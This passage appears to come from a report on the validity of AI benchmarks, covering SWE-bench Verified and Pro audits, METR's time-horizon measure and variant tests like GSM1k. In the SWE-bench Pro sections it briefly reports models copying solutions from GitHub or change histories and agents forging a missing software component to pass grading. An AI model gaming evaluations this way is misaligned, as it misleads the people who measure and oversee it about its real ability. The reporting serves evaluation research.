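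$$0.594 \times 138 \approx 82, \qquad \frac{82}{500} = 16.4\%$$

A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score 83.6%, so any higher score requires passing some tasks that the auditors thought nearly impossible. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, so its score alone doesn't show that it passed any of them.

Later scores are well above it. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April 2026, so it failed about 30 tasks and passed at least 51 of the 82. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that by September the top score on the leaderboard of the testing company vals.ai was 97.0%, which requires passing at least 67 of the 82.

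Memory is one explanation, but a model may also infer from a project's habits what its developers would have called a function, and the auditors may have been too pessimistic about some tasks. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. That sample is small and comes from three projects, and a flawed test would not show up in this review if the fix was wrong anyway. Still, the result is a reason to treat the 82 as an estimate.

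Anthropic examined whether memorisation explained Mythos Preview's improvement. *SWE-bench*, an online summary of the model's system card, describes a Claude-based checker that estimated the probability that each solution was memorised. The checker looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. Anthropic concluded that contamination did not explain the improvement. This is better evidence than the score alone, though a model that had memorised only what the tests require and wrote the rest itself would be hard to detect this way.

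The 82 flaws had been in Verified since 2024, but they mattered much less then. GPT-4o failed 334 tasks, so the flaws could explain at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 96, and the same flaws could explain 86% of those. Verified could distinguish a model at 20% from one at 40% quite well, but was nearly useless for distinguishing 80% from 81%. Mia Glaese, who worked on both Verified and the audit, said in the Latent Space interview that at this level the benchmark had begun to measure whether an agent could "correctly guess how to name a specific function".

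Stronger models also made the flaws easier to find. Her colleague Olivia Watkins explained that an unfair test is much easier to spot when a very capable model has produced a reasonable solution and failed than it is in the abstract. The reviewers in 2024 had no such solutions, which partly excuses them.

### SWE-bench Pro and the retraction

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, had released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and the fixes are longer than those in Verified. Scale chose public projects with strong copyleft licences, such as the GPL, to make it less likely that models had trained on the answers. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to keep it under the same open licence. Scale also added a separate set of tasks from private companies.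 The best models scored about 23% on the public tasks, against more than 70% on Verified. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public* presents the greater difficulty as providing a more accurate measure of an agent's "true problem-solving capabilities" in professional settings. But low scores don't establish that a benchmark is more accurate, because flawed tests also lower scores.

Pro soon took over Verified's other role as well. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, added Pro to a public dashboard meant to ground discussions of AI safety. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* calls the benchmark a clearer signal of advanced coding capabilities.

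OpenAI had run its memory probe on Pro before recommending it. The cases it found were rarer and milder than on the old benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The company reported no comparable review of Pro's tests. One day after the recommendation, a post on LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 random tasks, made with Claude's help, and begged readers not to switch. The audit found many tests that barely checked the requested change. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another, the original developers had made a mistake, and the tests required the model to repeat it.

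Scores on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined each flagged task with access to the code, and a researcher made the final judgement, labelling 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) as broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and identified 249 (34.1% of the total) as broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracts the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation.

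OpenAI named no replacement this time. It called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models.

### Why 30% broken does not mean a ceiling of 70%

One model had already scored 80.3% on Pro, so the 30% of tasks that were broken can't all have been impossible. The model passed about 587 tasks, and only about 512 were sound, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones.

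This is possible partly because "broken" includes tasks with weak tests, which an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers in OpenAI's second audit chose weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. The February audit of Verified was unlikely to find such tasks, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

A little algebra shows how the two kinds of error combine. Let *p* be the share of tasks for which a model writes a correct fix, *a* the share of correct fixes that fail the tests, and *b* the share of incorrect fixes that pass. The score is then

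$$S = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose that *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%. A model that is right half the time scores 45% + 10% = 55%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 81% + 2% = 83%. So the same tests can overstate a weak model's ability and understate a strong one's. A perfect model would score 90%, but a model that remembers the original fix can score higher, because it has a lower *a* if it satisfies hidden requirements that a model without that memory would miss.

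There is some evidence about *b* for Verified. The developers of the SWE-ABS tool wrote stricter tests and applied them to the 30 best entries. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that these tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that had passed, and that all 30 entries changed rank. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) gives the count as 2,184 of 11,041 fixes. This counts against Moritz Hardt's defence of benchmarks, which relies on rankings surviving such errors. However, stricter tests can also be wrong. *Patch correctness* notes that the developers first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 tasks because the tests demanded details of the original solution.

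Models could also obtain answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro in mid-June because some models copied the solution from a project's change history. Such copying raises a score even when the task has no faults.

### OpenAI as competitor and auditor

OpenAI sells coding models, so a benchmark's retirement can help or hurt its sales, and in July it stood to gain. The 80.3% score belonged to Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, as The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* had reported in June. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, against 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, the agent's overall score rose from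 65 to 76, ahead of Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI published its retraction the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

The February decision is harder to explain by self-interest. OpenAI criticised a dataset it had curated, gave its own model as the first example of contamination, and recommended a benchmark on which it trailed even Google's Gemini 3.

Evidence from outside OpenAI also gives good reason to believe that both benchmarks had serious flaws. Anyone can look up the Pylint and SymPy tasks and compare their descriptions with the tests. The LessWrong audit criticised Pro months before OpenAI did, and Scale later repaired or removed many of Pro's tasks.

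OpenAI's conclusions from these findings deserve more caution. Flawed tests and leaked answers make small differences near the top of Verified meaningless, but they don't show that coding ability had stopped improving. Outsiders also can't easily tell why the company audited Pro when it did rather than before recommending it.

### Replies and current practice

SWE-bench's creators disagreed with OpenAI about how much room for improvement remained on Verified. According to Latent Space, they put the ceiling at 87–95%, above the 83.6% that follows from the audit. In April 2026 one of them, Ofir Press, wrote on Hacker News that Verified was now saturated at 93.9%, but that developers whose models scored lower could still improve. He said that all benchmarks eventually become saturated and that his team was already building new ones. Another user objected that he hadn't addressed OpenAI's complaints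 about unfair tests and memorised solutions.

In June, Press (2026) did answer the second complaint. He argued that if public data gave models the answers, they would have done well from the start, but early scores were close to zero. This is a good argument that exposure alone isn't enough to solve the tasks. It's weaker against OpenAI's claim that capable models had an extra advantage on tasks with hidden requirements, because a model that can barely program can't make much use of a remembered function name.

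Scale's answer was a new version, released on 22 September 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe how they reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. Jeff Da had also worked on the original. When engineers rewrote unclear instructions after an audit, a second engineer who had never seen the original task had to solve it from the new text alone. The flaws had pushed scores in both directions:

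| Main flaw | Tasks repaired or discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading program or computing environment | 247 | Correct fixes fail |
| Tests check something the instructions never mention | 141 | Correct fixes fail |
| Tests miss part of the change | 34 | Incomplete fixes pass |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 22 | The task is too easy |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct fixes fail |
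| Other | 21 | Varies |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the engineers changed only the grading files, for example to run the relevant tests instead of a project's entire collection.

Dan and colleagues also changed the protocol. During their work, one leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and only 237 of those passes remained once the researchers blocked the site. In V2, a model can't reach the internet while it works, and the grader runs its fix in a fresh copy of the project. This stopped another form of cheating, in which agents forged a missing software component that they couldn't download.

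Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so V2 was nearly saturated when it was released. Dan and colleagues accept this and say that small score differences among the strongest systems on V2 don't reflect differences in capability. They recommend the full set for comparing cheaper models, which score as low as 87.2%, and for comparing cost and speed. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but the subset still doesn't separate the top four systems.

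Other organizations have treated Verified differently. Vals.ai has archived it as saturated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still had a section on Verified and Pro in June, more than three months after OpenAI asked developers to stop reporting Verified. Epoch AI assigns version numbers to its own Verified setup, and re-evaluated key models when it made major changes to the setup in February.

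*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) records that V2 is now the default version of Pro and that Scale keeps the old grader available for reproducing old results. Between the 80.3% reported for Claude Fable 5 in June and the 99.4% reported for Claude Opus 5 in the autumn, Scale removed 89 tasks, rewrote the instructions for many others and replaced the grader. Some of the difference may be progress, but a reader who sees both scores under the name SWE-bench Pro could easily take all of it for progress. In one group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every system had failed the same 18 before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those.

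## Case record: the METR time horizon and the claims built on it

A percentage doesn't show how hard the tasks were, so readers can't tell from the scores alone whether 80% on SWE-bench Verified is better than 60% on SWE-bench Pro. To address this, METR proposed in March 2025 to measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which METR's statistical curve predicts a given success rate, usually 50%. This let METR put models from 2019 and 2025 on one chart, which became famous well beyond AI research.

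### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one three-second task, the model has to identify which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it has to fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation, and in an eight-hour task, it has to write a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies. The suite includes 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less because the earliest models could do almost nothing longer.

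METR first timed professionals with about five years' experience, who knew the field but not the particular project. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks, METR had no such times and used researchers' estimates.

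Then the models tried. Each of them made about eight attempts at each task, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fitted a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, *p* is the predicted chance of success, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

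Claude Opus 4.5 makes a convenient example. METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 27 minutes for the 80% horizon. The function σ reaches 80% when its input is ln 4, so the two horizons determine the slope, and the slope gives the prediction for a one-hour task:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.585, \qquad p(60) = \sigma\big(0.585 \times \ln(289/60)\big) \approx 71\%$$

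Now suppose that a second, imaginary model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 41 minutes and an 80% horizon of 31 minutes. The same calculation gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Imaginary second model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 42% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 29% |

Opus 4.5 has a horizon 1.8 times as long, but the two models are nearly equal on one-hour tasks, so someone who wants help with hour-long jobs would learn very little from the headline figures.

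A model with a predicted success rate of 50% on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its estimates, reports this pattern for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

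### What the 2025 paper claimed

The main claim was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240), from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than any particular model's horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's estimate together.

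METR also forecast that, if the results carried over to real software work, AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month within five years. It counted a month as 167 working hours, and a simple extension of the trend reached that length between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Kwa and colleagues also checked the condition. On SWE-bench Verified, they again found exponential growth, but the doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They also rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones. They concluded that progress might still be meaningfully slower on the work that software engineers do in their jobs.

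In a small experiment with METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times and not the maintainers'. So a "three-hour task" on the chart is one that takes a capable newcomer three hours, while someone who knows the project might need 10 to 36 minutes.

The first version of the paper was called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A later version added the word "Software", which makes the title describe the tasks more accurately.

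### Working alone, replacing labour and dating AGI

Many people read the horizon as the time an AI can be left alone. Banyan Hill, a publisher of investment advice, wrote in its *Chart of the Week* that the chart shows "how long you can reasonably expect an AI system to keep working" before it gets stuck or needs help. METR rejects this reading. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a five-hour horizon may therefore finish a task that takes people five hours in much less time. It may also run all night without completing anything, and that would not raise its horizon.

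Later accounts also tend to omit the success rate. Natural 20, an AI newsletter, wrote that Opus 4.5 could "reliably" complete tasks that took experts over five hours, but the curve predicts failure about half the time at that length. The same newsletter credited "METR's own forecasting model" with a projection that AI could automate 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. METR's progress report for February (METR, 2026) describes the model as a simplified version of another group's, published by a METR researcher, so the newsletter had attributed one employee's forecast to the organisation.

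Claims about jobs go further beyond the data. METR explains on its page that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because the human times are those of newcomers, the tasks come mainly from three technical fields, and most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

Others used the chart to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could replace most workers, would arrive. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 essay from Second Thoughts, complained that readers had widely taken the study as confirmation of AGI within five years. It argued that the study provides little evidence about AGI, and that this evidence counts against the most aggressive forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, nevertheless called METR's measure the best benchmark available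 for extrapolating to very capable AI.

By 2026 the chart had been used to justify both building data centres and slowing AI development. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article by Kevin Roose reprinted in the Indian Express, describes investors who study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off, and companies that compete to beat each other's horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write that it also helped win support for a slowdown, including from Senator Bernie Sanders.

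Some later work cites the measure and keeps its scope. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced an update to the International AI Safety Report for policymakers in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They wrote that the length of "software engineering and related research tasks" that the best systems complete with 50% reliability had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Their sentence gives the kind of task, the success rate and the period. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It describes the resulting horizons as benchmark-specific summaries that depend on the choice of human baseline and family of tasks.

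### Kwa's note of January 2026

Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors, responded to the misreadings in a note that METR published in January 2026. He still believed in the core results, but thought many people had overstated their precision and drawn conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

On precision, he pointed to the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He couldn't say whether the model's true time horizon was closer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because the errors in their estimates are correlated. Even so, he saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

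Time horizons differ between kinds of task by much more than any of these errors. METR's follow-up work found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, which requires a model to work from what is on a screen. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. For some collections of tasks, the method may not work at all. OpenAI found that the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance jobs, didn't correlate with a model's success. Price should be a decent substitute for engineers' hours, and Kwa didn't know why there was no correlation.

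A horizon of some number of hours also doesn't mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work automated either, because a model that fails less often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will then take up more human time.

Kwa was most doubtful about horizons of months or years. Human projects of that length usually need several people, while every METR task is self-contained. METR also had no tasks that involved repeated exchanges with a person, so the measure doesn't show whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a person's job for three years with a manager's usual feedback, or with none.

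This uncertainty carries over into forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's model, a single parameter controls how much faster or slower later doublings of the horizon come than earlier ones. According to Kwa, changing that parameter can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to set it with. A reader who sees one of those dates beside METR's chart may assume that it came from the measurements, when it depends mostly on a guess about future growth.

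Kwa still defended the slope, one doubling every six to seven months, and the linear extrapolation that reached a one-month horizon in 2030. The slope could hold despite so much noise because the horizons span such a wide range. From GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes is a factor of 3,300, or almost twelve doublings. If o3's true horizon were half or twice the estimate, the count would change by only one. It also hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

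He was less confident about recent acceleration. His colleague Tom Cunningham had pointed out that METR lacked human completion times for most of its longer tasks. If its estimates for those tasks were systematically wrong, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

### A larger suite and a nearer ceiling

At the end of January, METR (2026) released version 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including more long ones than before. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, all from 2023 or later, so its long-term trend line combines old and new estimates. METR also found that the trend depended on the mix of tasks. People had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, so Cunningham's worry still applied.

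In its February progress report, METR already called the new suite "now nearly saturated". Estimating a time horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, solved some of the hardest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of 12 hours for the model, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

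Over a short period, noise on this scale can hide the trend. Lee gives a horizon of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, fourteen months before Opus 4.6. A line through those two models implies a doubling every 3.4 months. Using the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives 4.8 months, and using the top gives 2.1. METR's own trend is steadier because it uses more models, but Lee was right that nobody could yet tell how much of the apparent acceleration was real.

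Even the central estimate for the same model changed. Natural 20 had given Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14.5 hours, with an interval up to 98 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which probably explains why Lee found 12 hours in April. Anyone who had copied the older figure now had one that METR no longer endorsed.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

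### Unrealistic tasks and a 50% bar

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, and he finds it hard to name anything of substance that it does show. He objects that the tasks are contrived, because a program has to be able to score them, they involve no other agents, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

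METR largely concedes the first complaint. Witkin's list of differences from real work comes from the paper itself, and METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour. The group adds that in later work, performance dropped substantially when it judged results as a whole instead of by an automatic test. The remaining disagreement is about whether unrealistic tasks can still show the rate of improvement. The messiness check suggests they can, but both the tidier and the messier tasks it compares come from METR's suite.

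The complaint about the people METR timed is serious for the level of the chart but less so for its slope. METR's contractors were skilled, and most had attended highly ranked universities, but Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR left the failures out of its times, which may make the tasks look shorter than they are. But if all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. The slope changes only if that factor grows or shrinks with the length of the task. The missing human times for the longest tasks are therefore a bigger problem than the size of the sample.

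In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus discussed the reaction to Mythos Preview. He accepted for the sake of argument that METR had made its chart carefully. He objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar when reliability is the main weakness of generative AI, that the chart covers only software tasks, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had worried that Mythos "broke" the chart. Marcus replied that requiring a higher success rate would leave plenty of room on it.

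METR agrees about the software. On reliability, it answers that the 80% horizons in the 2025 paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate (every 204 days). It expects a similar trend at still higher reliability levels. This is weaker support than it looks, because each model's 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as its 50% horizon. Kwa writes in a note for METR that the two aren't fully independent estimates. Better results on very long tasks can also lower the 80% figure. So when The Decoder inferred from Opus 4.5's short 80% horizon that the model "mainly shines on longer tasks", it may have been describing an effect of the curve fitting as much as the model's abilities.

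Marcus is right that there is no data at 99%, but a stricter threshold on the existing tasks wouldn't supply it. The curve for Opus 4.5 would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, which mostly shows that the curve shouldn't be extended that far. Kwa estimates that a real measurement would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero. This standard would be hard to meet, given how many broken tasks OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

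Critics have since gained better evidence, drawn from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents independently completed research tasks inside the company. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

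Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such data with extrapolations from METR's chart. He finds that at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

The 2025 paper gives reason to expect a gap of this kind. METR had found that newcomers to a codebase take up to 18 times as long, and OpenAI's estimates presumably assume staff who know the company's code. That could explain much of the difference in level, though probably not all of it. It wouldn't explain a difference in growth, and four months of one company's data can't establish whether growth differs. Naam's comparison is strong evidence against applying a horizon from the chart to work inside a company. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements,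 since he compares the internal data with extrapolations from them.

### A flat stretch in the scale

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on 26 models and the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of human time, used the same function for all models, and estimated its shape from the data.

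The function is close to a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, whatever their length. A model that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold and moved the same distance up METR's chart. GPT-4's horizon, about four minutes, falls in this flat range.

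To test whether their version was better, Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curves on some families of tasks and predicted the results on others. Their estimates did better than METR-style ones on all twelve accuracy measures they tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and a few of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same.

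Their statistical model also gives each AI an overall ability score, based on all the tasks and not converted into time. Surprisingly, after rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a very good record of general ability on its tasks, and a slightly worse record of the human hours marked on its axis.

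Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth, and they assume that the tasks are representative and the human times meaningful, both of which Witkin disputes. But their result undermines the idea that every doubling is the same amount of progress. They also warn that there is no reason to expect the straight line to continue for longer tasks. Another flat stretch could lie beyond the range of the existing suite, and a METR-style fit wouldn't reveal it.

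### The update of November 2026

METR moved into that range on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research and development. The update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the updated plot. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. On tasks that a program can check, progress continued along an exponential curve. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models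 also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

One likely reason for the difference is that developers can train a model by trial and error on anything a program can grade, which includes METR's kind of task, as Kwa had pointed out in January. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies build for training, which is hard. Having people judge the work avoids that problem, but it costs more, and there is no obvious way to express a finding such as "no useful evaluations" in human hours.

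The new tasks also make it harder to compare the update with earlier figures. The seven-month doubling time came from the models of 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks, most of which people had timed. The 3.6-month figure comes from later models and a suite with much longer tasks. Some of the change is surely real, since the 2025 paper had already found a doubling time of 143 days, under five months, for the models of 2024. But version 1.1 had shown that the mix of tasks affects the trend, and Nguyen and Fithian had shown that an hour of human time needn't mean the same thing at every task length. The ratio of the two doubling times is therefore not a reliable measure of how much AI progress has accelerated.

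Later coverage has begun to misstate the original doubling time. The 2025 paper reported seven months, but Newsroom America writes that the original plot showed a doubling every four months.

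## Experiments that set new problems against an old benchmark

SWE-bench Pro and METR's longer tasks were both harder than earlier tests. When a model scores lower on such a test, its old score may have been too high, or the new problems may just be more difficult. Researchers can separate these explanations only if they control how hard the new problems are.

A variant test is a set of new or altered problems meant to match an existing benchmark in difficulty. If a model does much worse on it, something specific to the old problems was helping the model, such as leaked answers or years of tuning on the same test. A successor benchmark is usually designed to be harder. A low score on it shows that the old test did not cover the new tasks, but the old score may still be accurate for the old ones.

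Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divide a fall in accuracy into three parts. In simplified notation:

$$S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}} = \text{inflation} + \text{added difficulty} + \text{chance}$$

A large enough test makes the chance term small. A variant test measures inflation only if the added difficulty is close to zero, and most disputes over variant tests are about whether that condition was met.

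### ImageNet, rebuilt

By 2019 researchers had been improving image classifiers on ImageNet for almost ten years. They chose designs and settings by their accuracy on the same test photographs, so some of the progress might have been adaptation to those photographs. To check, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set with 10,000 new photographs. They took these from Flickr, which the original makers had used, and kept to a similar upload period. Paid online workers, following the original instructions, picked out the photographs that showed a given object.

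Every model did worse. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a simple formula (in percentages) predicted each new accuracy quite well:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

Each point that a model gained on the old photographs therefore came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been adapting their models to the old photographs, the later models should have gained less on the new ones. Gains were also larger on the new images for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, where the slope was 1.69. Recht and colleagues concede that the slope wouldn't reveal adaptation that had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

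The researchers suspected that the new photographs were slightly harder to classify than the originals. To test this, they built three correctly labeled versions of the new set from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed only in how often workers had picked a photograph as an example of its object. For comparison, workers picked the original ImageNet photographs 71% of the time.

| How the researchers chose the photographs | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
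|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Picked most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of how the researchers chose photographs could therefore move the average score by 14 points. Even the matched set was harder than intended. Only about ten workers had judged each new photograph, so some unclear photographs got a high share by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the shares again and corrected for this error. They estimate that only 3.6 (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7 points remain unexplained.

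That leaves roughly a third of the fall to be explained by inflation or any other cause. The replication is much better evidence about rankings, and it supports Moritz Hardt's defence of them.

### Two rewrites of GSM8K

GSM8K, the collection of grade-school word problems, was an obvious candidate for contamination by 2024, when the top models scored above 95% on it.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K, and checked the match in three ways. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models that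 predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Because difficulty was so well controlled, a lower score on the new problems is good evidence that a model's GSM8K score was inflated. The largest drops were about 8 points. Models from the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at nearly every size, while the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, dropped little or not at all. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's exact text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

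Because the models' scores fell by different amounts, GSM8K could misrank two models with similar scores, which was much less of a problem on ImageNet. Schmon concludes more generally in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark has to be validated together with the system it tests, since the same score can support different inferences about systems with different training histories. A model with an inflated score could still have some skill, as Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved over half of the new problems.

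For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with variable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Scores fell for 22 of 25 models. Gemma2-9b fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, but GPT-4o only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

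The new numbers, however, were often larger. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* examines the template that the paper uses as an illustration. The original question is about 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can't produce the original question. The post estimates that the larger numbers alone would lower a small model's chance of getting the arithmetic right by 4.5 points for Phi-3.5-mini and by under one point for Llama3-8b. Phi-3.5-mini's score actually fell by 5.9 points across all the templates.

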